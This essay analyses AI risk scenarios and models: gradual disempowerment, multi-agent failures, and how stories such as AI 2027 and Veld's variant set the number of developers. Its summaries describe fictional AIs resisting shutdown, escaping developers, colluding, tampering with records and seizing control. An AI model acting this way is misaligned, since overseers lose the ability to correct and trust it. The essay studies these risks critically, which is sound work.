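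The safeguards in this story all fail because anyone who intervenes alone loses out to someone who doesn't. If six safeguards were independent and each had a 50 per cent chance of working, there would be a 98 per cent chance that at least one worked, but that figure is far too high when they share a reason to fail. The story is less convincing about regulators, because power stations and quarries are hard to move to a laxer country, and a large market can impose its rules on foreign sellers, as the European Union often does.

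The fastest version takes little more than a year to reach its crisis. Automated trading organisations give away houses and food, which delights the public and makes governments hesitate. Three of these organisations then begin to cover the Earth with factories, dividing it into sectors to avoid fighting one another. Humans die out even though the organisations remain at peace.

### Economy, culture and state

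*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that large institutions serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and the institutions depend on people to do the work. The paper argues that the importance of this dependence is easy to underestimate, because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

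In the United States, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, and wages for about 60 per cent of national income. Companies therefore make what people want. If AI does the work, wages will no longer be people's main source of income. States also depend on people, because they need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Ideas, too, have needed living people to spread them, so a movement that destroyed its own followers tended to die out. If AI systems could make and pass on culture among themselves, such a movement could survive without human followers.

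Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect an unhealthy economy and an unhealthy state to make each other worse, rather than one correcting the other. Suppose AI companies earn most of the income. They can spend it on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, which brings looser rules and more income. Voters respond by demanding that the state tax the companies and pay everyone a benefit. The benefit supports people, but the state now gets its revenue from AI instead of its citizens, and they depend on the state for everything they buy. The state therefore has less reason to listen to them and more power over them. If they then ask it to protect them from manipulative AI content, it also gains control over what they read. This can happen without any AI seeking power, and every system may be doing what its user asked.

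*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a simpler path, in which people lose their jobs and then can't afford to survive. It recommends managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. Taxes and benefits would block that path, but they could also make people dependent on a state that no longer needs them.

The best evidence for this part of the argument comes from states that depend on oil revenue, which are often less responsive to their citizens. Norway is an exception. It was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in the state's source of revenue. But Norway still needs its citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so it is weak evidence about a state that needs them for none of these things.

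Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but decide little, from absolute disempowerment, in which people can't get food, land or energy because richer AI-run buyers outbid them. They consider even relative disempowerment an enormous loss, and think absolute disempowerment could end in extinction. A reader might accept the first outcome but doubt the second, since a small share of a vastly larger economy would be enough to feed everyone if people kept that share.

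### Dangerous abilities in many hands

The competition stories require a large part of society to take part. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) describes one danger of that kind and another that requires only a few people out of a great many. The first is a hypothetical climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than the real one, where ordinary decisions to drive or clear trees would add up to devastation.

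For the other, Bostrom supposes that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In the imaginary case, governments couldn't confiscate all the glass and batteries, and they couldn't keep the method secret because scientists elsewhere would rediscover it. Very few people want to destroy a city, but some would do it out of hatred, greed or delusion, or to see what would happen. Bostrom calls people who would do such things, even if they suffered greatly for it, the "apocalyptic residual".

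He hypothesises that some level of technology would make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless societies changed three present conditions: states can't reliably stop small groups from acting, no body can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary widely. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the population or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false.

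The danger depends on both how easy the act is and how much harm it does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five could make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, one success would be enough to cause a catastrophe. The risk would then depend on how many people had the ability. Suppose one person in a million would use it. If 1,000 specialists had the ability, there would be about a 0.1 per cent chance that any of them would use it. If ten million people had it, about ten of them would.

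Those ten might still fail. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, had money, trained chemists and an interest in mass killing, but its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995 killed about a dozen people. The motive exists, but the sect's knowledge and money weren't enough to kill on a much larger scale. An AI that explained every step would remove some obstacles but leave others, such as materials and practical skill.

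Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored firms make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs to own a synthesis machine. A developer can control access to its model in a similar way, unless it has published the parameters. He thinks general protection would require far more surveillance and much stronger global government. Whoever ran such a system would have something close to the dominance that supporters of wide diffusion want to prevent.

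### Failures between systems

Systems that behave acceptably on their own can still do harm together. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two booksellers on Amazon were asking millions of dollars for a book about fruit flies. One seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, to be slightly cheaper. The rival's software set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's, presumably to buy the cheaper copy and resell it. Either rule would have been harmless against a fixed price. Together they raised prices by about 27 per cent in each round (0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.27), until the book cost more than $23 million and somebody eventually corrected the price.

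Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divide failures involving multiple AI systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination occurs when systems have compatible goals but still get in each other's way. Conflict arises when their goals are incompatible, and collusion when they cooperate in ways that people don't want. The paper's case studies cover AI drivers that fail to coordinate with unfamiliar partners, falsehoods that spread through networks of AI systems, and agents that attack an overseeing agent without being prompted to.

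In Critch's "flash war" scenario, two countries each use AI to watch for attacks, and each promises to retaliate with everything it has. One country's system malfunctions and reports an attack that never happened. The threats on both sides turn what would normally be a minor fault into a war that kills everyone. Putting humans in charge of the final decision doesn't help if their standing orders are to believe the system and retaliate.

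An AI good enough to be trusted with such weapons should be able to foresee this danger and warn its owners. But leaders might trust a system with war because it had done well at other tasks, without knowing whether it was good at managing a crisis.

People often have several systems check the same work to catch errors. If each of three checkers misses 5 per cent of faults independently, all three miss about one fault in 8,000. If they share blind spots, all three may miss one in 20. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* points out that an operator would then see several confident systems agreeing, which looks just like success. The agents that attacked Hugging Face all came from OpenAI, so failures between systems can also occur with only one frontier developer.

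### Whether people would step in

Owners and voters keep their legal powers in all of these stories, and two governments might be enough to stop the catastrophe even if millions of actors contribute to it. The United States and China together account for about two fifths of the world economy and are home to most of the frontier developers. Their governments have regulated companies and fought wars when much less than human extinction was at stake.

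Christiano and Critch would reply that each government fears falling behind the other, and that by the time both are alarmed, they depend on what they want to stop. This reply is strongest late in the process. Earlier, while AI still relies on a few chip makers and human-run power stations, two governments could slow it down if they wanted to, and their main difficulty would be reaching an agreement they both trusted.

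Another objection is that honest, loyal AI systems would warn their users. A president's AI adviser, for example, would tell him that current policy was going to kill him along with everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues answer that making each AI faithful to its user isn't enough, because every user can be under pressure to do what harms them all. Governments have acted slowly on climate change despite decades of accurate warnings, but they have avoided nuclear war, where the harm would be immediate and would include the leaders themselves. They would probably treat a warning of extinction within five years more like the nuclear threat, and a warning that citizens would lose some influence each year while growing richer more like climate change.

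Looking after people also might not be a serious handicap in competition. Suppose most AI-run companies reinvest 99 per cent of their income, while one group reinvests 95 per cent and spends the rest on human welfare. If they all earn the same returns, then by the time the others have grown 10,000-fold, that group has grown about 6,900-fold (10,000^(0.95/0.99)). Its size relative to the others has fallen by less than a third. But keeping people in charge may also slow a company down. If waiting for human approval halved a company's growth rate, it would grow only 100-fold while the others grew 10,000-fold, leaving it with one per cent of its former relative size. The size of the handicap therefore depends largely on whether people can supervise AI without having to approve each decision.

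Supporters of wide diffusion say it also spreads defences, as Buterin argues about air filters and bug-finding tools. This is a good answer to some attacks by small groups. Bostrom agrees that a vulnerability can close when protection becomes affordable, but people would be exposed until then, and he thinks there may be no such protection against nuclear weapons. Air filters and secure software do very little against the production web, because nobody is attacking and the companies are selling people things they want to buy.

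*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual accounts for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption. This is a problem for Kasirzadeh's scenario, since riots, war and blackouts would also stop chip factories and data centres, and perhaps the AI-driven harm with them. But by then the interruption would itself be a disaster. The criticism is less damaging to the story in which everyone prospers while losing influence, because nothing in that story disrupts the chip supply.

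### Telling it from ordinary economic change

Job losses, rich technology companies and a falling share of income for workers could all be signs of gradual disempowerment, but ordinary automation can also cause them. Rising wages wouldn't rule out disempowerment. In a model that Kulveit and colleagues illustrate, wages rise at first because AI makes the remaining human work more valuable, then collapse before automation is complete.

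"Gradual Disempowerment" proposes measuring AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital, how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. These figures would show how much people had delegated to AI, but not whether people could take it back. For example, a company might delegate nearly every decision to an AI that it could quickly replace.

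A better test is whether people still get their way when it costs AI-run organisations money. British handloom weavers lost their trade to machines in the early nineteenth century, but factory workers and their allies later won a ten-hour day despite opposition from many owners. That was ordinary economic change, because the owners still needed workers and Parliament could still overrule them. Researchers could track how often court orders, strikes, boycotts and new laws that went against the interests of heavily automated companies changed what those companies did. If they did so less often as AI's share of decisions rose, while the laws on paper stayed the same, disempowerment would be a better explanation than ordinary economic change.

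Organisations such as banks and hospitals could also test their dependence on AI directly by running without it for a week each year and recording what went wrong. If the exercise became more dangerous every year, or managers began to refuse it because the losses would be too great, people would be losing the ability to intervene, even if employment and wages still looked healthy.

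## How scenario writers choose the number of actors, and what follows

A scenario's writer has to decide how many AI developers there are and how far apart they start. Much of the plot depends on this choice, though it may take only a sentence and be easy to miss. Five recent scenarios and sets of scenarios handle it in very different ways.

### The plots and their premises

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one. In the scenario, the other companies are three to nine months behind OpenBrain. The leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is about six months behind in mid-2026.

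OpenBrain therefore has rivals. By early 2026 several have released models at least as good as OpenBrain's previous one, and one of these models is open-weight. But OpenBrain already has a better model, which makes its algorithmic research 50 per cent faster. If its rivals had no such help, a year at that rate would give OpenBrain an extra six months of progress, so a three-month lead would grow to nine months. By the summer of 2027 the other American companies can no longer compete, and their calls for regulation come too late.

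The story splits into two branches that autumn, when researchers find evidence that OpenBrain's newest AI, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning its goals conflict with those its developers intended. If the company continues anyway, AI eventually kills nearly everyone. If it shuts Agent-4 down, the American president makes the trailing companies sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, and a small committee of company leaders and officials ends up controlling an obedient superintelligence. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they aimed for predictive accuracy and don't recommend either course.

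Yudkowsky and Soares use far fewer actors in the story in the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It follows an AI called Sable and Galvanic, the company that trains it, while other developers stay in the background. Galvanic leaves Sable to work on hard mathematics problems overnight, and Sable forms plans of its own. It gets copies of itself out of the company, earns money and recruits human helpers. It later causes a pandemic that leaves people dependent on AI for treatment, and humanity dies out.

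The book gives no figure for Galvanic's lead, and its argument doesn't depend on one, since Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same result whichever company builds superintelligence first. They offer the plot as one possibility among many, and argue that one can predict that a strong chess program will beat an amateur without predicting the moves. They propose an international halt, and suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Researchers at their institute, MIRI, have drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes to stop dangerous advances until AI development can proceed without such risks.

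*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026) is a variation on *AI 2027* that Steven Veld wrote with help from the original authors. In it, OpenBrain has two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only one month behind at the start of 2027. DeepCent is more than six months behind until Chinese hackers steal one of OpenBrain's models.

In Veld's version, Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and joins forces with DeepCent's AI. After a whistleblower leaks the evidence against Agent-4, NeuroMorph merges into Elaris, and the government has Agent-4 and Elaris's AI, Elara-3, test each other. The president then orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down and sells most of the company's computing power to Elaris. By then Agent-4 has copies elsewhere. It publishes its parameters and offers its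 services to governments that fear American dominance, and more than a dozen countries start to use it.

In December an Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris data centre, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if American AI keeps advancing. The three AIs then agree to leave the Earth to humans and divide the rest of the universe. DeepCent's AI gets half, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 and the people it serves get the other quarter. The AIs design a system called Consensus-1 to enforce the agreement. The story starts with four developers, but by the end three AI systems decide nearly everything.

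*The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, sorts five scenarios by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether development is centralised under one dominant actor or decentralised among several. Each scenario has two endings. In one scenario with gradual progress, a few companies deploy capable agents and take over their markets, and the endings differ in whether governments can still challenge those companies.

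The Centre for Future Generations team began with nine yes-or-no questions, which give 2⁹ = 512 possible worlds. It threw out the worlds it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten stories. One question was whether there is a "clear front-runner", defined as a developer at least a year ahead of its competitors. *AI 2027* is probably the best-known story about a single dominant company, but that company, OpenBrain, wouldn't meet this definition.

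In July 2026 AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, a plan written as a story. It describes what the team thinks should happen, not what it expects. In the story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the plan. Instead, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, companies make their AI research public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier.

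| Scenario | Developers at the start | Lead | What happens to the rivals | Ending | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | One American leader, several trailing American companies, one main Chinese company | 3–9 months | They fall too far behind, and in one ending the leader gets their computing power | Extinction, or control by a small committee | None recommended |
| The Sable story | One company, with others in the background | No figure | They play little part | Extinction | An international halt |
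| Veld's scenario | Three American companies, one Chinese | 1 month over American rivals, more than 6 over China | One merges, and another has to sell its computing power | Two misaligned AIs get three quarters of space | Prepare ways to verify a treaty in advance |
| Centre for Future Generations | One dominant actor or several | At least a year for a "clear front-runner" | Depends on the scenario | Ten endings, with no likelihoods | Choose policies that work in many futures |
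| *AI 2040* | The existing companies, later dozens | Shrinks as companies publish their research | They catch up | Superintelligence in 2040, with power widely spread | A verified deal between the United States and China |

In the forecasts, the number of developers is a starting assumption, but in *AI 2040* it follows from the policy. In extracts from a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez about the plan (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo said it would be terrible for a few chief executives or one president to control the AI. He thinks other companies and countries will catch up naturally if nobody runs an intelligence explosion and everyone publishes their research.

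The plan still leaves much power with two governments. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander explains that they would control the supply of new chips, track down about 98.5 per cent of the existing ones and put them in data centres that both sides can inspect. Companies would go on training models under a limit on capability that the two governments raise together. By the plan's estimate, a secret project with the remaining 1.5 per cent of computing power would need more than a decade to get a decisive advantage. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has almost no procedures for deciding which uses of the computing power to permit. One reader commented under the AI Futures Project's announcement that a government that believed in superintelligence would probably take over the companies. If so, the plan's dozens of developers might be reduced to a few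 national ones.

### What Veld's scenario can and can't test

Veld's scenario is the closest available to an experiment on the number of developers, because it changes that number and keeps much of the rest of *AI 2027*. He kept the same dates to avoid changing too many things at once.

But he made two large changes, giving OpenBrain close rivals and letting Agent-4 resist being shut down. His smaller changes made alignment slightly easier, the American government somewhat more competent, and AI better at persuading and manipulating people. Any of these changes, or several together, could have caused the different ending, so it can't be attributed to the number of companies.

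Two more scenarios would help to separate the two large changes.

| | Agent-4 accepts shutdown | Agent-4 resists shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals 3–9 months behind | *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Missing |
| Rivals 1 month behind | Missing | Veld's scenario |

Suppose groups of players acted out each combination many times, and people kept control of AI in 40 per cent of the games based on *AI 2027* and 60 per cent of those based on Veld's scenario. If people also kept control in 60 per cent of games with close rivals and an obedient AI, and in 40 per cent with distant rivals and a resisting AI, the close rivals would explain the whole improvement. If those two results were reversed, the AI's resistance would explain it, odd as that might seem. If both were 40 per cent, neither change would help without the other. The two existing scenarios alone are not enough to tell which of these cases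 is true.

In one missing story, the rivals would be close and Agent-4 would accept shutdown. The government would probably lose only about a month by switching off the best model, because Elaris and NeuroMorph would have models nearly as good. DeepCent would also have to manage without Agent-4's help. In the other, the rivals would be far behind and Agent-4 would resist. It could still escape to China, but the United States would probably have no comparable AI to test it with or replace it. If these guesses are right, close rivals improve the outcome and resistance makes it worse, and Veld's ending mixes the two effects.

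To check this, someone would have to keep alignment, government competence and persuasion the same in all four stories. Randomly assigning several groups to each combination would also be better, since a single story reflects its writer's judgement as much as the change in assumptions. The method wouldn't be hard to try, because the AI Futures Project already runs tabletop exercises in which people play companies, governments and AIs.

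Another weakness of Veld's scenario as a test is that the one-month gap doesn't last. By August OpenBrain's lead is growing because Elaris has lost time by keeping its AI's reasoning in readable text, which is safer but less efficient. The gap is therefore already wider when Agent-4 appears in September. The story might have ended differently if the rivals had stayed a month apart until then.

Veld's ending also turned out more like that of *AI 2027* than he expected. Both use an AI called Consensus-1 to enforce a treaty, an idea he admits he took from the original. He tried an ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it protected the interests of many nations, but ran into problems with both. He can't say whether that reveals something about the world or only his lack of imagination. Because one story borrows from the other, their similarity is weak evidence that several rivals would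 agree to a treaty enforced by an AI.

The grid isn't an independent check either, because the Centre for Future Generations consulted twenty experts, including Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who both helped write *AI 2027*.

### Three effects of a close race

Veld thinks a close race matters mainly because companies race harder, they release powerful models earlier, and the world ends up with a greater variety of them.

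A company with close rivals has less time to spend on safety. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo polled about a hundred people at a talk, some 40 per cent of whom worked at leading AI companies. He asked how far ahead a company would be when it fully automated its AI research, and how much of that lead it would give up to proceed more safely. The typical answers were about three months and about a third, which leaves about one month for extra safety work. If the lead were only one month, giving up a third would leave about ten days. A show of hands is crude evidence, but many of these people were in a position to know how their employers think.

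In Veld's scenario, though, racing harder changes very little, because OpenBrain already uses only 3 per cent of its computing power for alignment in *AI 2027* and can't use much less. Starting with a more careful leader would have shown more of the damage from competition, so Veld's ending probably makes close races look safer than they are.

He thinks early release helps because companies need customers and investors, so the public sees what AI can do while there is still time to react. In his story, a NeuroMorph model removes a safety check from hospital software and four patients die. The deaths and rising unemployment make people take the leaked evidence about Agent-4 seriously, and Elaris eventually devotes 20 per cent of its much larger stock of computing power to alignment and control. One commenter doubted that four deaths would have that effect and guessed that it would take about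 10,000. If the commenter is right, earlier release of powerful models leads to more accidents without making people much more cautious.

Veld is unsure whether variety helps or harms. Suppose each company has a 40 per cent chance of producing a trustworthy AI and a 60 per cent chance of producing an untrustworthy one. With three companies whose chances are independent, there is a 78 per cent chance that at least one AI is trustworthy and a 94 per cent chance that at least one isn't. The outcome then depends on whether trustworthy or untrustworthy AIs have the advantage.

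A trustworthy AI finds it easier to prove that it is trustworthy, and people will support it if they can tell it from an untrustworthy one. Its opponent can break laws, deceive people, act without permission and exploit any field where attack is easier than defence. In the story, Agent-4 and DeepCent's AI put their chance of a successful takeover at only 10 per cent, and much of that depends on turning humans against each other. Waiting wouldn't help them, because the United States has far more computing power and would soon make Elara-3 much more capable than they are. Veld thinks they would have won with more time before that happened. He also says he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the AI Futures Project, which is partly why Elaris succeeds at it, so the favourable ending depends on an assumption unrelated to the number of companies.

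Kokotajlo liked the scenario but found its series of upheavals, followed by a grand treaty, a bit too fast and optimistic. He thought the United States might have kept racing and won, or that a world war might have followed. He still takes the plot seriously because similar things happen quite often in the team's tabletop exercises. That is some evidence that informed players find such moves natural, but weaker evidence of what governments would do.

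Another reader suggested replacing the invented companies with real ones and writing a separate scenario for each possible leader, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic behave differently. This is a fair criticism of explaining the outcome by the number of companies alone. With three companies, the outcome could be very different if the most careful one is a month ahead rather than a month behind.

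### Why stories have few characters

Every additional actor makes a story harder to write, because any two actors can trade, spy on each other, fight or merge. Four developers form six pairs, but twelve form 66, which is too many for a reader to follow. In Veld's scenario, a merger and a forced sale reduce three American companies to one within a year. Real companies merge too, so the plot isn't absurd, but it also makes the story easier to write.

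Some writers say which choices they made for convenience. Veld thought the AIs' deal could plausibly have held or collapsed, and he wrote the version where it holds largely because that was easier to model. Alexander says that the United States is wise in *AI 2040* by "narrative fiat", and that he had the intelligence explosion start soon after people hand some powers to AI in 2040 "just for narrative flow". He would be willing to wait until 2100 if the AIs advised it. Without these notes, readers couldn't tell which events the writers believed in and which they chose for convenience.

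*AI 2027* was written by starting in the present and repeatedly asking what would happen next, with many restarts from scratch. This method could also favour a single leader. Suppose that in every three-month period there is a 20 per cent chance that another company overtakes the leader. The most likely outcome in each period is that the leader stays in front, so a writer who always chooses the most likely outcome will keep the same leader to the end. But the chance that this company leads throughout eight such periods is only 0.8⁸, or about 17 per cent, so the story can make the race look more stable than it is.

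Vivid detail makes this harder to notice. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 professional forecasters to estimate the chance of events in the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would then suspend relations. The second event includes the first, so it can't be more likely, but the forecasters gave it an average of 0.47 per cent, against 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the whole story easier to believe. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

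In the same way, a story in which one company leads, its AI deceives it and a foreign power steals the model can feel more likely than a bare statement that AI causes a catastrophe. The story must be less likely, because its details, including the single leader, lower its probability. Yudkowsky retold the Poland experiment in a 2008 chapter on how people misjudge global risks.

Stories on the other side are open to the same fallacy. Critch's story of automated companies also needs a long series of events, and so does any detailed account of AI spreading harmlessly. The fallacy doesn't weaken broader claims, such as Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a superintelligence would win somehow, which could be likely even if every particular way of winning is very unlikely. But it is a reason not to treat the number of companies in a story as a finding when the writer chose that number at the start.

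Even when a grid of scenarios covers many combinations, somebody still has to choose which ones become stories. The Centre for Future Generations excluded the 64 of its 512 combinations that had a clear front-runner, a narrow American lead over China and no international agreement. It reasoned that a developer a year ahead of everyone must also be a year ahead of China. That is right if the developer is American, but the team defined a narrow American lead as anything less than a year, so the rule also excludes a Chinese developer that is a year ahead of everyone.

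The team also left out worlds in which powerful open-weight models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It didn't think these worlds unlikely, but it considered misuse more relevant to policymakers. That is a reasonable choice for planning, but it means that the share of the ten endings in which wide diffusion turns out badly is not an estimate of how likely that is. When competitive open-weight models from China appeared, the team gave its fastest scenario an extra ending with more developers in more countries. The update was sensible, but it shows how quickly news can change how many actors seem realistic.

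### What a detailed story can reveal

Kokotajlo and colleagues say they tried to be as concrete and quantitative as possible because claims about the future are often frustratingly vague. They did this even though it meant describing only one of many possible futures.

This has worked in at least one case. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote "the company shuts down the dangerous AI" as an event on a particular date, which let people ask why such a clever system would allow it. That question is easier to miss when the sentence is part of an argument. Kokotajlo now admits that this was a flaw in the slowdown ending, and Veld wrote his scenario partly to fix it. Kokotajlo says it also made him think carefully for the first time about what two misaligned AIs might do if one country stole the other's model.

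Veld's treaty, under which rival AIs agree to be bound by a third system, is another example. The agreement is easy to describe, but when Veld worked out how it would operate, he found that the third system would have to run on most of the world's AI chips, and that companies would need nearly a year to make enough chips that could run nothing else. For the first few months, governments would have to switch off about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power and watch for hidden data centres and weapons laboratories. Readers who thought a balance between several AIs would be easy to maintain might reconsider.

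Detail is less useful for revealing actors the writer left out. Readers can check whether each event in *AI 2027* follows from the last, but it took an outside critic, Buterin, to ask why everyone else's defences hardly improve. To test the choice of how many actors to include, someone has to rewrite the scenario with different actors.

### One project or several

Governments can influence how many developers there will be, even if nobody knows the number. In *AI 2027* and in Veld's scenario, the American president reacts to the danger by concentrating computing power in one company. *AI 2040* recommends nearly the opposite. Its authors want "multiple companies across multiple countries" to advance slowly and safely, and Kokotajlo wants the companies to be open about everything except the models' parameters, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

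Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined the choice for Forethought in *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024). The main attraction of a single project is ending the race between Western companies. In Veld's scenario, an American company is one month ahead of its nearest American rivals and six months ahead of China. If it stops alone to work on safety, it loses its lead after a month, but a project that included all the American companies could stop for six months before China caught up.

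A law that made all American developers slow down together would provide the same six months as a merger and leave several companies in existence. The case for merging therefore depends on whether a government could enforce such a law. One project is easier to watch than five, but the officials watching it may have more reason to want it to succeed.

The gain also depends on the six-month lead being real. Chinese hackers steal a leading American model in both *AI 2027* and Veld's scenario, and after that a pause is much riskier. Hadshar and Davidson thought a single project would have uncertain effects on both security and the race with China. It would have fewer sites to defend and more help from the government, but a national superintelligence programme might also alarm China into trying harder. Merging the companies would not fix weaknesses in the hardware supply chain. *America's Superintelligence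 Project* (2025) warns that American data centres rely on key components made in China, many of which an adversary could compromise.

Their strongest objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. If there are several developers, customers, governments and employees can go elsewhere, and a company that tries to use its AI for a coup would face rivals with similar systems. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests safeguards such as a team that estimates risks independently of the people who manage them, and contingency plans in case insiders try to seize power. These would help, but unlike a competitor's staff, the team would still answer to the project's leaders.

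Veld's story suggests another reason to delay a merger. The government can have Elara-3 test Agent-4 because different companies built them. If the companies had merged in the spring and trained one model together, there would have been no second AI to run the tests. The benefit is limited because Agent-4 tampers with its records, human scientists can't interpret the results with confidence, and AIs from rival companies may share blind spots.

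Hadshar and Davidson found it very unclear whether one project would be better, but thought it would probably be worse because it would concentrate power. They recommended trying to make either arrangement safer instead of pushing for a merger. That seems sensible because so much depends on the particular government and companies, although competition may already have reduced the number of projects by the time a government has an answer.

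### Keeping AI scarce or preparing for its spread

Governments also have to decide how many people outside the leading companies should have powerful AI. Supporters of nonproliferation would guard models' parameters, restrict chips and discourage open-weight releases. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that this can't work for long, because each ability becomes cheaper to reproduce once someone has achieved it. Stopping everyone from reproducing it would eventually require controlling quite ordinary computers.

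She would rather use what she calls adaptation buffers, the periods between when a frontier developer first reaches an ability and when that ability is widely available. Society can use that time to prepare, for instance by fixing software or screening orders for dangerous DNA.

The length of a buffer depends on how fast costs fall. Suppose the first company spends $1 billion to train a model with some dangerous ability, and a criminal group could afford $1 million. The cost has to fall by a factor of 1,000, or about ten halvings, before the group can train a similar model. That takes about six and a half years if the cost halves every eight months, and a little over three if it halves every four. The buffer can end at once if someone steals the model or publishes its parameters.

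One of the Centre for Future Generations' endings, "Decentralised mayhem", shows how people might waste a buffer. A company makes a breakthrough in 2027, and four months later a competitor releases an open-weight model that is about as good. The competitor builds in protections against misuse, but by December a group of researchers has removed them. The group warns everyone to improve their computer security, but few people listen, and a wave of automated hacking follows. By the end, the United States, the European Union and China have banned the open publication of large models, and small businesses have to pay the closed AI companies for protection. A country that fails to use its buffer may therefore still end up with nonproliferation, but only after the damage has happened.

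Toner's approach and nonproliferation conflict less than their supporters sometimes suggest, since keeping a model secret for longer also lengthens the buffer. They do conflict over who gets access during the buffer. Hospitals, banks and software developers can prepare better if they can use the new AI early, but each additional user might misuse it. A developer can reduce that risk by letting defenders use the model over the internet without releasing its parameters, though the defenders then depend on that developer.

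Preparation also works better against some dangers than others. A company can fix a software fault within days of learning about it. But if a new ability makes it much easier to build a weapon that has no affordable defence, three or even six years of preparation may not be enough, and supporters of nonproliferation have a strong case for guarding that ability as long as they can. Neither preparation nor nonproliferation protects much against a developer that misuses its own AI or loses control of it, because that developer has the ability before the buffer begins.

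*AI 2040* would shorten the buffer by having companies publish their research, which would let others reproduce each advance sooner. But it would also require both governments to agree before anyone trains a more capable model, so they could lengthen the buffer by waiting until people had defences against what such a model might do. The buffer's length would then be a political decision, and the buffer would last only as long as both governments were willing to enforce it.

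## What formal models find when developers are added

Formal models isolate the effect of the number of developers better than written scenarios do, as long as the reader knows what else the modeller has assumed. A modeller can add a developer by changing one number and recalculating the result, without having to write a new story.

### How many failures it takes

Suppose five developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of losing control of a powerful AI. If one failure is enough for a catastrophe, the risk is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. If all five have to fail, because a single well-behaved system could stop the others, the risk is 0.1⁵, or 0.001 per cent. Two people who agree on each developer's chance of failure could therefore give total risks that differ by a factor of about 40,000, depending on how many failures they think a catastrophe requires.

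Yudkowsky and Soares's view is close to the 41 per cent case, since they expect the first superintelligence to defeat everyone else. Buterin's is closer to the other case, because he expects people with slightly weaker AIs to be able to defend themselves. In an intermediate case, where three of the five systems have to fail before the rest can no longer cope, the risk is about 0.9 per cent.

All these figures except the 10 per cent assume that developers fail independently. If the five developers always fail together, the risk is 10 per cent, the same as with one developer, whether one failure is enough or all five are necessary.

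Partly correlated failure is more realistic. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a shared flaw that makes all five systems fail, and otherwise each has about a 5 per cent chance of failing independently. Each developer's system still fails 10 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one fails drops from 41 to about 28 per cent, but the chance that all five fail rises from 0.001 to 5 per cent. Similarity between systems therefore reduces the risk somewhat if one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, but greatly increases it if people are relying on the good systems to stop the bad ones.

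Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that advanced AI systems will probably be similar to one another. Training a system costs far more than running it, so most users will run copies of a few systems, and developers who are behind will tend to imitate what worked for the leader. If he is right, the first powerful systems will be either mostly trustworthy or mostly untrustworthy.

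Developers can also share a weakness when their models are quite different. In 2026, Meta and Google both had incidents during tests of their AI systems, and both incidents involved Irregular, an outside contractor that tests the security of AI systems. That alone doesn't show who was at fault, but a mistake in one contractor's methods could affect every developer that relies on it for tests. An outsider comparing only the models would miss this connection.

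### Cutting corners to win

So far we have assumed that each developer has a 10 per cent chance of failure, however many rivals it has. Most people who model AI races think rivals raise that chance, because a developer that fears losing will take fewer precautions.

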